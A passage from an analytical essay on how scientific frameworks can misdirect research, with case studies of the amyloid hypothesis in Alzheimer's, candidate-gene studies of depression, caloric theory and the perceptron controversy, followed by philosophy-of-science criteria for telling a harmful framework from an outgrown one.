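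The third figure is probably the fairest count of trials, because nobody presents the symptom-treating drugs as based on a rival theory of the disease. The NIH figure is probably too high, since a project can mention amyloid without relying on the hypothesis, or even while criticizing it. Tesi's figure is a guess, and his struggle to get meetings with drug companies may have influenced it.

The last row is the least reliable. Guth calls these the 12 largest trials, but his list includes only trials that sponsors terminated. It therefore leaves out the main lecanemab trial, which was an amyloid study with 1,795 participants and a positive result. It also leaves out two trials of the diabetes drug semaglutide, which had 3,808 participants between them. Three of the 11 amyloid trials on the list were extensions of earlier ones, so the list counts many patients twice.

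Amyloid was by far the largest single target, but most trials tested something else. Because amyloid had the best genetic evidence, a share of 40 or 50% could be about right in Kitcher's model, but 90% would be hard to defend.

These counts are mostly recent, but critics complain chiefly about the 1990s and 2000s. Behl gives two examples from that period. In the 1990s, researchers published evidence that nerve cells in Alzheimer's fail to break down and clear their own waste, but the idea got little attention for more than ten years. Researchers also discovered that the gene variant APOE4 greatly raises the risk of the disease, but then studied it mainly for its effects on amyloid. Behl describes much of his review as personal opinion, though the publication dates are easy to check.

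### How the other drugs fared

If better treatments existed, some should have begun to appear once companies tested them. Guth counts 321 trials of drugs that targeted neither amyloid nor tau, and says almost all of them failed. In the two large trials of semaglutide, some biological markers improved but patients' thinking did not. Simufilam, tested on 1,125 people, failed on both of its main measures. The antibody AL002 reached its target, a receptor on the brain's immune cells, but did not help patients. Drugs aimed at tau did no better. Guth's list includes bryostatin and Tesi's drug XPro1595, and he finds no type of drug that produced a lasting benefit.

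This is the most damaging evidence against Alkon's estimate. Alkon and Tesi suggested that they had promising treatments which companies would not back, and anyone can check how those treatments did. A critic can reply that these drugs came out of neglected lines of research, and that 30 years of proper support would have produced better ones. That may be true, but it is a different claim, and nobody can test it.

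Another reply is that all the trials treated people too late. In families with the inherited form of the disease, brain changes begin 15 to 25 years before symptoms. Guth himself suspects that timing is a large part of the problem. He points to a 2025 study of such families, which gave the first evidence that an anti-amyloid antibody may delay dementia if people take it before symptoms appear. The same antibody had failed in people who were already ill.

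Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis explain their failed trials by saying that patients were treated too late, so they have to accept the same explanation when drugs with other targets fail. If the explanation is right, most of the trials are weak evidence about which theory is correct. The field's worst mistake may then have been treating people after they became ill, which researchers on both sides did.

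Guth also argues that the sponsors of the 12 large trials should have known better, because in every case someone had already published an alternative account of the disease. This is true, but it is a weak argument, because the earliest paper he relies on, from 2010, showed that amyloid-beta can kill microbes in a laboratory dish. That gave companies a reason to wonder whether amyloid might be protective, but it didn't give them a different drug to test.

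Some of his dates don't fit either. He matches a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone with a review from 2015, but the trial's registration number falls between those of two trials that began in 2012 and 2014, which suggests it was registered before the review. He also says that companies took a third BACE inhibitor, a drug that blocks one of the enzymes that produce amyloid-beta, into phase 3 after the first two had failed. But the trial of the third one on his list began in October 2016, three months after a new trial of the second, and a trial of the first ran until early 2018. The warnings seem clearer in his account than they can have been at the time, which is what hindsight bias would produce.

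### The antibodies that clear amyloid

Several countries have approved lecanemab and donanemab, two antibodies that remove amyloid. Schneider-Joseph reports that they slowed patients' decline by 27% and 35% in their phase 3 trials, which lasted about 18 months. If decline is steady, a patient who has taken lecanemab for 18 months is about as ill as an untreated patient after 13 months.

In April 2026 Cochrane, an organization known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence, published a much less favorable review of this whole class of drugs. *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* (Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues, 2026) combined 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants. After 18 months the average benefit for cognition was 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16). With an effect that size,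 a random patient on an antibody would do better than a random patient on placebo about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the drugs did nothing. *Competing values, conflicting views* (Lasserson and Sarkar, 2026) gives the average as 0.85 points on a test whose usual versions run to 70 points or more.

The drugs also raise the risk of brain swelling, which scans showed in 119 of every 1,000 people on an antibody and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo, according to Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*. Nonino and colleagues called the drugs' effects on cognition and disease severity trivial. They concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to help patients meaningfully, and that future research should pursue other approaches.

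Hardy, Bart De Strooper and others objected at once, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s Disease*. Only two of the 17 trials tested lecanemab or donanemab. Most of the others tested drugs that had already failed, several of which cleared little amyloid. In an invented example, if 15 trials test useless drugs, two test drugs that slow decline by 30%, and all the trials are the same size, the average slowing is 3.5%, which is not the effect of any of the drugs.

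Hardy has consulted for Eisai and Lilly, which sell the two approved antibodies, but the objection is still sound. Snyder, Tampi and colleagues (2026) repeated it at length in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws*. Their co-authors include Selkoe and Aisen, as expected, but also Tansey, whom others in the field had discouraged from studying inflammation.

*Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease*, a later appraisal of the review, puts the two drugs' individual benefits above the pooled average but still below the usual thresholds for a difference that matters to patients. It also points out that most of the pooled antibodies cleared plaques poorly or not at all, so Nonino and colleagues had not tested whether clearing amyloid helps, a question that bears directly on the hypothesis.

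Missing these thresholds is poor evidence against a drug if one that stopped the disease completely would miss them too. On one common 18-point scale, patients in these trials began about 3 points from a perfect score and lost about 1.5 more on placebo, so a drug that stopped the disease completely could have beaten placebo by only about 1.5 points. Guth, while arguing that the approved drugs do little, cites a 2025 finding that even a complete halt would fall short of the published threshold for people with mild dementia.

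Long-term results matter more, because a drug that slows the disease itself should leave people who started early permanently ahead of people who started late. Schneider-Joseph sees preliminary signs that the benefit lasts. The psychiatrist Robert Howard, who defended the Cochrane review, says that after three years there was no difference between patients who had taken the drugs from the start and those who had spent the first 18 months on placebo. If Howard is right, the drugs relieve symptoms for a while without changing the course of the disease.

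Schneider-Joseph goes too far in saying that a 30% slowing proves amyloid has some causal role. Swelling and other side effects may have revealed to some patients and doctors who was getting the real drug, and Nonino and colleagues had concerns about this. The result still counts against the charge of misdirection, because the best evidence of slowing so far comes from drugs that the amyloid hypothesis inspired, and a field with fewer amyloid researchers might have developed them later.

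### What would refute the hypothesis

Many old people have amyloid plaques without dementia. Costa and Liloia (2025), in *Are current etiological theories of Alzheimer's disease falsifiable*, cite a study in which more than 60% of people over 85 had considerable amyloid but fewer than 10% developed dementia. They complain that supporters responded to such results by revising the hypothesis, for example by blaming small clumps of amyloid instead of plaques, or by lengthening the delay between amyloid and symptoms.

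Some revisions of this kind are reasonable. In the version Schneider-Joseph defends, amyloid builds up for about 15 years and does its damage by making tau spread, and tau closely matches the symptoms. This explains why healthy people can have plaques and why late treatment helps so little. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can always argue that a failed trial started too late.

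In *Fallacies in Neuroscience* (Herrup, 2022), the neuroscientist Karl Herrup asked his colleagues what experimental result they would accept as refuting the amyloid hypothesis, and said the field lacked the courage to answer. Schneider-Joseph answers by predicting that within 12 years a treatment aimed only at amyloid will slow decline by at least 75% in a rigorous trial. He would give up the prediction sooner if a safe drug cleared amyloid very well in people without symptoms and made no substantial progress towards that figure. One such trial could report in 2027.

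The amyloid hypothesis could have set the field back even if it is true, and a clear refutation would not show that it had. Suppose amyloid does start the disease, but by the time people have symptoms they also need treatment for inflammation or tau. A field that neglected inflammation and tau would then have lost years.

### The manipulated images

In 2022 the public learned that the neurologist Matthew Schrag had found signs of image tampering in papers that supported the hypothesis. One was an influential study that *Nature* published in 2006 and has since retracted. People sometimes treat the affair as proof that the whole field rested on fraud.

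The dates rule that out. Hardy and Higgins published their hypothesis 14 years before the *Nature* paper. By the time that paper appeared, researchers had found mutations in all three genes and companies had begun developing drugs against amyloid. The paper may well have done real harm by leading people to waste work on the particular form of amyloid it described. But without it, the main evidence for the hypothesis would be the same, and so would Neve's and Itzhaki's complaints about grants. People can crowd into one area without any fraud, as in the streetlight experiment.

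### How much of the charge survives

The records support the first three links fairly well. Researchers adopted the hypothesis, some people changed their plans because of it, and a large share of the research effort went to amyloid, though less than the angriest critics say. The charge is weakest at the fourth link, because nobody has identified a better treatment the field could have had.

The trials since 2019 should lower confidence that broader funding would have led to an effective drug, but not to zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone in 2019 put the chance at 50%. They also thought that at least one of the alternatives had perhaps a 60% chance of showing a clear benefit by 2026 if broader funding would have led to an effective drug, and a 2% chance if it would not have. After seeing no clear benefit, that person should lower the 50% to about 29%. Using Alkon's upper figure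 of 15 years, the expected loss is then a little over four years. Someone who thinks the later trials all treated patients too late in the disease would barely change their mind.

A weaker version of the charge does not depend on Alkon's estimate. Guth counts 153 amyloid trials and 22 aimed at inflammation. If returns diminish as in Kitcher's model, researchers probably learned less from the last few dozen amyloid trials than they would have by spending the same money on inflammation or infection, even if those ideas had also failed. Selkoe's remark about broader research suggests that some leading supporters of the hypothesis would accept this weaker charge.

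## Candidate genes, caloric and perceptrons

Nobody has shown that Alzheimer's researchers could have had a better treatment by now. Geneticists looking for the causes of depression did have better methods available, at least in later years, but many kept using a worse one. The caloric theory of heat, by contrast, was false but helped physicists reach results they still use. In the case of the perceptron, an early neural network, people blame its critics rather than its supporters for misdirecting the field.

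### Genes chosen for their biology

Depression runs in families. *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder* reports that twin studies of more than 21,000 people put the genetic contribution at 37%. In the 1990s, searching the whole genome for the variants responsible would have cost far too much, so researchers tested "candidate genes", whose known biology suggested a role in the illness. A favourite was SLC6A4, which codes for the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells. Common antidepressants block that protein. Some people have a version of the gene with an extra 44 DNA letters, and a typical study compared how often people with and without depression carried each version. Other studies tested whether a variant mattered only in people who had been through something like childhood abuse.

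*The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, reports that a search for articles on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few groups agreed. Meta-analyses covered 26 of the genes, and seven gave a statistically significant result, compared with the one or so expected by chance. But journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, and combining published studies doesn't remove that bias.

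The studies were also far too small. One meta-analysis of SLC6A4 combined 39 studies with a total of 6,836 depressed people, or about 175 per study, and estimated that the variant raised the odds of depression by 9%. According to the review, researchers would need about 9,600 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. By the standard formula, a study of average size had only about a 10% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold.

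Small studies miss real effects, and they make most reported discoveries false. Suppose 10 out of 200 genes really influence depression, and each gene is tested in one study with a 10% chance of detecting a real effect. On average, researchers will find one of the ten, but 5% of the other 190 genes will pass the test by luck, adding nine or ten false discoveries. Since researchers chose every gene for its biology, they would have a plausible explanation for each false discovery.

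Richard Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 genes that depression researchers had studied at least ten times. They fixed their analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. Across several definitions of depression and several kinds of hardship, they found no clear evidence that any of the variants they tested was associated with depression, alone or in combination with hardship. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. Border's co-author Matthew Keller, quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), stressed that depression is heritable, but through a great many variants that each have a tiny effect.

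Genome-wide association studies replaced candidate-gene studies. They test hundreds of thousands of variants across the genome without starting from a guess about biology. Laboratories could not do this cheaply until about the mid-2000s, so nobody can fault a researcher in 1998 for not doing it. In 2015, the review *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* said that genome-wide studies had quickly displaced candidate-gene studies but had not clearly identified any variants for depression either. They needed much larger samples, and by 2026, according to *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, they had linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to the illness.

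A fairer baseline for the early years is the same framework with better statistics, which required no new technology. Researchers could have planned a few large studies together instead of many small ones. They could also have divided the 5% threshold by the number of genes they were testing, a correction statisticians had known for decades. In the example of 200 genes, the correction would cut the expected number of false discoveries from nine or ten to about 0.05. Recruiting enough people would have been hard but not unrealistic, since the 39 studies of SLC6A4 had together already recruited about 70% of the cases the review calls for.

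The argument that candidate-gene studies did harm is strongest for the years after genome-wide studies became practical. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) covers candidate-gene studies that researchers were still publishing between 2012 and 2019. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, a study of patients in Pakistan, found no link between its six genes and depression, but recommended both studying the same six in more detail and doing genome-wide studies. For some research groups, though, the realistic alternative may have been no genetic research at all, because a single clinic can afford a small candidate-gene study but perhaps not a genome-wide one.

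### A fluid that does not exist

In the late eighteenth century, many chemists and physicists thought heat was a weightless fluid, called caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. They thought heat spreads out from hot bodies because caloric particles repel each other. According to teaching notes from the London School of Economics, caloric had two states. "Sensible" caloric raised a body's temperature, while "latent" caloric took up room in the body without making it hotter. Squeezing a body could turn latent caloric into sensible caloric.

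Pierre-Simon Laplace used this idea to correct the speed of sound. Isaac Newton had assumed that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave compresses it, which gives

speed = √(pressure / density)

For air at 0°C this gives about 280 metres per second, but the true figure is about 331. Laplace reasoned that the wave warms the air by squeezing latent caloric out of it. Warmer air pushes back harder, so the wave travels faster. His correction multiplies Newton's speed by √γ, where γ is the ratio of the heat needed to warm a gas by one degree at constant pressure to the heat needed at constant volume. Joseph Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter had measured this ratio as 1.3748, which gives 328 metres per second. Physicists still use the formula, which requires only that sudden compression warms air and doesn't depend on caloric existing.

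Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, relied on caloric even more heavily in his 1824 book on heat engines. As Salvi and Schettino (2019), in *Sadi Carnot's Réflexions and the foundation of thermodynamics*, describe, he compared an engine to a waterfall. Heat "falls" from a hot boiler to a cold condenser and does work on the way, as water does when it turns a wheel. The amount of water is the same at the bottom as at the top, and Carnot assumed that the amount of heat was too. His central principle was

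work done / heat involved = F(temperature of boiler, temperature of condenser)

where F is the same for every ideal engine, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else. To see why, imagine an engine that gets more work than this from the same heat. Part of its work could drive an ideal engine backwards, which would lift all the heat back into the boiler. The rest of the work would then have come from nothing. The argument depends on the false assumption, because if heat disappeared on the way down, the second engine could not simply put it all back.

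In the 1840s, Julius Robert Mayer and James Joule established that heat and work can turn into each other. An engine must therefore release less heat than it takes in, and the difference is the work it does. De Oliveira (2025), in *Reflections of Sadi Carnot*, shows how the German physicist Rudolf Clausius rescued the theory from 1850. Clausius gave up the claim that an engine releases as much heat as it takes in, and kept the claim that the work obtained from each unit of heat taken in depends only on the two temperatures. He could no longer appeal to perpetual motion, so he relied on the principle that heat doesn't pass from cold to hot by itself.

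Suppose an ideal engine takes in 1,000 joules of heat at 500 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and releases heat at 300 kelvin. Carnot would have said it releases all 1,000 joules. In Clausius's version, it does 400 joules of work and releases the other 600 as heat. Dividing each amount of heat in Clausius's version by its temperature gives 2 both times (1,000/500 and 600/300). Clausius made this ratio the basis of a new quantity, entropy, and used it to state the second law of thermodynamics. Carnot was right that something passes through an ideal engine undiminished, but that quantity is entropy, not heat.

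Some of Carnot's conclusions turned out to be wrong. For example, de Oliveira derives from Carnot's theory that the heat needed to warm a fixed mass of gas by one degree depends on the gas's volume, which is false for an ideal gas.

Philosophers disagree about how much credit the false part of caloric theory deserves for the theory's successes. Stathis Psillos (1994), in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat*, argues that Carnot's theory and the laws about compressed gases never depended on heat being a substance. Hasok Chang replies, in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, that beliefs about material caloric were central to those successes. Laplace's formula stands without caloric, as Psillos would expect, but Laplace reached it by thinking about latent caloric, which supports Chang. Chang's point matters more here, because judging whether a framework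 helped research requires asking how people reached their results.

Sadi Carnot may have drawn on another failed theory. His father Lazare had based his mechanics of machines on collisions between perfectly hard bodies, a choice John Norton calls "historically ill-fated". Norton thinks Lazare's mechanics gave Sadi a template for his own theory, and that nobody can say whether Sadi would have arrived at his theory without it.

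A critic could still say that caloric held physics back, because a rival theory was available. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli had described a gas as moving particles that speed up when heated. In 1798 Count Rumford noticed that boring a cannon seemed to produce heat without limit, which is hard to explain if heat is a fluid stored in the metal. Mendoza (1961) notes in *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* that half a century passed before Joule extended these experiments and accurately measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. In the meantime, other scientists reacted with hostility when John Herapath and John James Waterston tried to revive Bernoulli's approach.

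The delay may therefore have been real, but caloric was probably not its only cause. The theory's best users did not hold it dogmatically. Antoine Lavoisier and Laplace adopted it in a joint article only after expressing serious doubts. According to *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work* (2013), Carnot wrote that many experimental facts seemed "almost inexplicable in the present state of this theory". He also left handwritten notes on the conversion of heat into work, which were not published until 1878, long after his death. His book also had few readers. William Thomson in 1848 and Clausius in 1850 said they had been unable to find a copy and knew its ideas second-hand.

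Caloric theory is one of the clearest historical examples of an outgrown framework. Clausius removed one of its assumptions and built on the rest.

### The book that took the blame

Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that would learn to recognize patterns. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. This design cannot learn some easy tasks. Suppose there are two inputs, each either on or off, and the output should be "yes" when exactly one is on. With both off, the total is zero and the output should be "no", so the threshold must be at least zero. Each weight must be above the threshold, because either input alone should produce a "yes". But then the two weights together are also above the threshold, so the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on. An extra layer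 of units solves the problem, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train more than one layer.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved a series of such limits for networks with one layer of adjustable weights. They offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about networks with more layers. Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. According to the usual story, it stopped research on them for more than a decade. Minsky more or less agreed, telling an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those".

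For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and found that most of the field had left before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University gave up in about 1965 or 1966 after repeatedly failing to train a second layer. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran short of money and ideas at about the same time. It hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it the programming language LISP, and moved on to building a robot. Rosenblatt carried on until his death in 1971. But Marvin Denicoff, then at the Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt, said Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money "well before" the book. As in the ulcer case, much of the decline came before the publication that people blame for it.

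The decline began before the book was published, so the book did not start it, but its authors may have helped to. Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt since the late 1950s and had published several of his objections by 1961. He also advised the SRI group, and Olazaran thinks he probably influenced its change of direction. But perceptron researchers largely knew about their difficulties without Minsky. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network. Widrow said he had stopped because he failed to solve that problem.

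In Olazaran's view, the book gave the "last push" and made it hard for anyone to come back. In a later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he attributes the sweeping interpretation of the book to the rise of symbolic AI. Researchers in that tradition wrote programs that followed explicit rules, and they benefited from having no serious competitor. Olazaran belongs to a school of sociologists who hold that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so he was likely to find a social explanation whatever had happened. His dates, which do not depend on that theory, are the more valuable part of his work.

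After the field largely gave up on neural networks, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States continued to study them through the 1970s. But *Between the Booms*, a history column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, reports that AI textbooks no longer discussed neural networks by the 1980s. The missing training method, backpropagation, became widely known only in 1986, although Paul Werbos had described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

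The most surprising evidence of a loss comes from Papert, one of the people accused of causing it. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that the celebrated neural network demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He meant that intellectual fashion, not better technology, had brought neural networks back. But if he was right about the computers, researchers went without those demonstrations for some 15 years largely because so few people were trying to produce them.

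Fifteen years is an upper limit, and it applies only to the demonstrations, not to what came later. Papert describes one of those demonstrations, a network that took 2,232 training cycles to learn the two-input task above. According to Communications of the ACM, backpropagation needed a great deal of data and computing power to do anything useful, and neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. A commenter on the forum post *The Perceptron Controversy* likewise argues that the necessary hardware would have been too expensive 20 years earlier. If more people had persisted, the field would probably have had its training method some years sooner, but today's large networks might not have arrived much earlier.

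It is also hard to call the people who left unreasonable. Widrow's group applied the learning rule from its neural networks to antennas, and engineers elsewhere used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines and to speed up modems. The formula for lost hours subtracts the value of this other work from the loss caused by leaving. Still, the field as a whole would have done well to keep more people on multilayer networks, for the reason Kitcher gives in the case of continental drift.

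Minsky and Papert's theorems were correct, but people did harm by applying them to networks the theorems did not cover. Papert complained that more than half of their book was about surprising things perceptrons can do. A sound criticism can misdirect a field, just as a framework can, if people think it rules out more than it does. Critics of the inner–outer distinction risk misdirecting alignment research in the same way.

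### The cases people remember

Denicoff, who spent decades funding research, said he had often heard scientists claim that they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars. Something like that turned out to be true of neural networks, which is why people still tell the story. Most of the other scientists he heard this from were presumably wrong, and nobody writes histories of their projects. The perceptron case therefore shows that abandoning an approach too early can set a field back, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

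Stories about useful errors have the same problem. Salvi and Schettino introduce Carnot alongside Dmitri Mendeleev, who arranged the chemical elements by atomic weight instead of atomic number, the correct basis, and still correctly predicted undiscovered elements. Historians remember both men because their partly wrong ideas proved useful. Someone who read only about such people would think false assumptions were good for science.

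Frameworks that worked are the hardest to notice. In the eighteenth century Joseph Black separated heat from temperature, which people had often confused. This divided one vague subject into two, much as the inner–outer distinction did, and it succeeded so well that it now seems like plain fact and nobody asks whether it misdirected physics. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn, whom Olazaran quotes, observed that textbooks written after a scientific revolution hide that it happened and make earlier scientists seem to have been working on today's problems.

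Suppose 100 out of 1,000 frameworks did harm. If half of the harmful ones and only 2% of the rest became well known, there would be 50 famous failures and 18 famous successes. Someone who read about all 68 would conclude that about 74% of frameworks do harm, when the true figure is 10%. Correcting the estimate would require knowing how likely each kind of framework is to become famous, which nobody knows.

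A base rate for harmful frameworks would have to come from a sample chosen without regard to outcome. A historian could list every new framework reported in one field's review articles in a given year and follow each for the next 20 years. Famous cases such as candidate genes or the amyloid hypothesis can show how a framework does harm and what records to check, but they give no reason to think in advance that the inner–outer distinction is likely to have done harm.

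## Evidence that separates a harmful framework from an outgrown one

Researchers eventually replace most frameworks, good or bad, so a field abandoning one doesn't show that it did harm. Physicists gave up the caloric theory of heat, but it had helped them reach results they kept. Most geneticists also gave up the candidate-gene approach, whose studies of depression produced very little that lasted. A critic needs findings that would be more likely if the framework did harm than if the field simply outgrew it.

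Philosophers of science have mostly studied how to tell a good research programme from a bad one, which is a slightly different problem.

### Lakatos on progressive and degenerating programmes

Imre Lakatos thought people should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than one theory at a time. The theories in a programme share a "hard core" of claims that researchers decline to give up. Researchers also make further assumptions, called the "protective belt", which they change when a prediction fails. Newton's laws of motion and gravity, for example, are a hard core. To predict a planet's path from them, an astronomer also needs assumptions about the masses and positions of the bodies involved. If the planet strays from that path, she can keep the laws and look for another body pulling on it.

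Since people could protect almost any theory in this way, Lakatos added a test. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return, and he was right. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialized society, and they came up with an explanation after it happened in Russia.

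The inner–outer distinction divides a problem and makes no predictions by itself, so this test is hard to apply to it. Another of Lakatos's ideas, the degenerating problem-shift, fits better. He developed it to criticize the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), each of Carnap's attempts raised smaller problems, some of which raised smaller ones still, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. In the extreme case of such a shift, researchers solve only problems that they created while working on the original one. Lakatos did not object to a change of problem if the new one was more important.

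A critic could sample papers from each year and ask whether someone who had never learned the framework would recognize the problem each paper addresses. A steady rise in the share of unrecognizable problems would be some evidence that the framework was harmful. But every technical field has problems that outsiders wouldn't recognize, so the critic would need to compare the trend with trends in other fields of a similar age.

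Such verdicts can also go out of date quickly. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the research programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence that people scored much higher than their parents or grandparents had, a change that genetic differences could not explain, and the environmental programme moved ahead of the hereditarian one.

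Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend saw a dilemma here. If funders abandon every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered. If the verdict never affects what anyone does, it is hard to see its use. Lakatos replied that he was offering appraisal, not advice, and that researchers could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. That is enough for someone judging past research, who doesn't have to decide what to fund. But it also means that researchers who stayed with a degenerating framework were not necessarily unreasonable.

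Classifying a programme as progressive or degenerating also doesn't show how much it held the field back. A programme with one surprising prediction confirmed in ten years counts as progressive, but it held the field back if an available rival would have had five confirmed. A degenerating programme may have done no harm if there was nothing better to work on.

### Laudan on acceptance and pursuit

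Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as reliable enough to build on, for instance in deciding whether a drug is safe to give to a volunteer. They pursue it when they work on it. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* quotes Laudan's remark that the theories scientists pursue are often "less worthy of belief" than their rivals. Whitt's *Theory Pursuit* (2023) gives the example of John Dalton's atomic theory, which many chemists developed and used in their research for most of the nineteenth century while declining to accept it.

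A framework does harm mainly when researchers spend time and money pursuing it, so showing that it was false doesn't settle whether it did harm. *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021) points out that "choosing" a theory can mean accepting it or pursuing it, so two scientists can seem to disagree about a theory's success when they really disagree about whether it is worth working on.

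Laudan also proposed a rule for each decision. Scientists should accept the theory that solves the most problems, counting important problems for more, and it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is solving problems faster than its rivals. *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990) criticizes the second rule. *Rationally warranted promise* lists several alternatives to it from other philosophers, such as judging an idea by how fertile or coherent it might become.

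Laudan's rule for pursuit is closer to a measure of harm than anything in Lakatos, because it compares a framework's rate of progress with its rivals'. But it doesn't adjust for how many researchers each one has. In the earlier example with 100 researchers, the crowded approach A would look like the better tradition, although an extra researcher would have contributed far more to B. An approach that nobody has tried has no rate of progress, so the rule can't be used to assess a charge like Pope's.

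### Kuhn on lost answers

Thomas Kuhn argued that a science can lose answers when it changes frameworks, an effect philosophers now call Kuhn-loss. A standard example is phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought things gave off when they burned. Phlogiston theory attributed the similarities among metals to the phlogiston they were all thought to contain. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry of oxygen replaced the theory but, for a long time, offered no explanation for those similarities. A critic who counts what the new framework achieved but ignores the explanations lost in the change will overstate the harm the old framework did.

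According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn held that a new framework must keep nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some qualitative explanations. He also held that there are no rules for weighing one solved puzzle against another. This makes harm difficult to estimate, because harm is a difference in progress and people may weigh the same results differently.

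Kuhn gave a reason to expect even a flawed shared framework to help somewhat. He thought that in fields without one, rival schools spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals and make little progress together. If he was right, anyone who compares having a framework with having none should account for the effort that researchers without one would spend on those arguments.

### What each hypothesis predicts

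Lakatos, Laudan and Kuhn help people judge how good a framework was, but none of them measures how much it harmed research compared with a stated baseline. The most useful evidence for that comes from places where the framework had little or no influence, and from the years after people dropped it.

| Where to look | If the framework did harm | If the field outgrew it |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies | People noticed them and explained them away, and the explanations led nowhere | People noticed them and explained them away, but some explanations led to new findings |
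| Who reached the later results first | People outside the framework, with similar resources | People inside it, or outsiders who built on their work |
| What happened when people dropped it | Work sped up, even with the same tools | Work sped up only when a better theory or tool arrived |
| What the successor reused | Little except perhaps raw data | Concepts, methods or results |
| Approaches its users rejected | Some later worked, and users had given the framework as their reason | Most failed when others tried them, or users had rejected them for other reasons, such as cost |

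The row on anomalies is the weakest. Kuhn thought scientists in any normal period ignore anomalies or explain them away if they can, so a critic learns very little from finding that they did. Sometimes they are right to. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly during the year, but nobody could detect the shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. His supporters could say that it was too small to see, which sounds like an excuse, but better instruments detected it in 1838. Astronomers also kept Newton's theory for decades after learning that it could not account for a drift in Mercury's orbit. They gave it up only when Einstein's theory replaced it, and Lakatos thought they were right to wait. The critic therefore has to check whether anyone learned something from the explanations.

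Researchers outside the framework reaching a result before those inside it is better evidence that the framework was harmful, but only if the comparison is fair. A large group outside the framework may get a result before a small group inside it simply because it has more people. The outsiders may also have learned from the insiders' mistakes, for instance by skipping an experiment they knew had failed.

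A burst of progress after a field drops a framework is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. People usually drop a framework because something better has come along, so a burst is likely whether the framework was harmful or only outgrown. Comparing groups that dropped the framework at different times would be more informative. Suppose one laboratory dropped it in 2010 and another in 2015. If both sped up in 2013, when a new instrument became affordable, the instrument is the likelier cause. If each sped up within a year of dropping the framework, the framework was probably slowing them down.

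Caloric theory and candidate-gene research differ quite clearly in whether their successors reused anything from them. Clausius built on a corrected version of Carnot's main principle, whereas Border and colleagues found that the favourite depression genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. Reuse shows that a framework produced something of value, but a rival might have produced the same thing sooner, or something better.

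The strongest evidence that a framework did harm would be that its users rejected an approach because of it and the approach later worked. Such a case bears on three links in the critics' causal claim: that the framework changed a decision, that it diverted effort, and that the effort had a better use. It is much weaker evidence if the approach needed data or computers that nobody had at the time. Critics should also count the bad approaches that users rejected for the same reason. If a framework led a field to reject one good approach and nineteen hopeless ones, each of which would have taken a team a year to try, it saved nineteen team-years. Whether that outweighs the loss depends on how long the good approach was delayed and how useful it was.

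A useful framework can also become harmful while people are still using it. Candidate-gene research was easier to defend in 1998 than in 2015. Before collecting any of this evidence, a critic should therefore say which years the charge covers and which baseline it uses.

### Tests from process tracing

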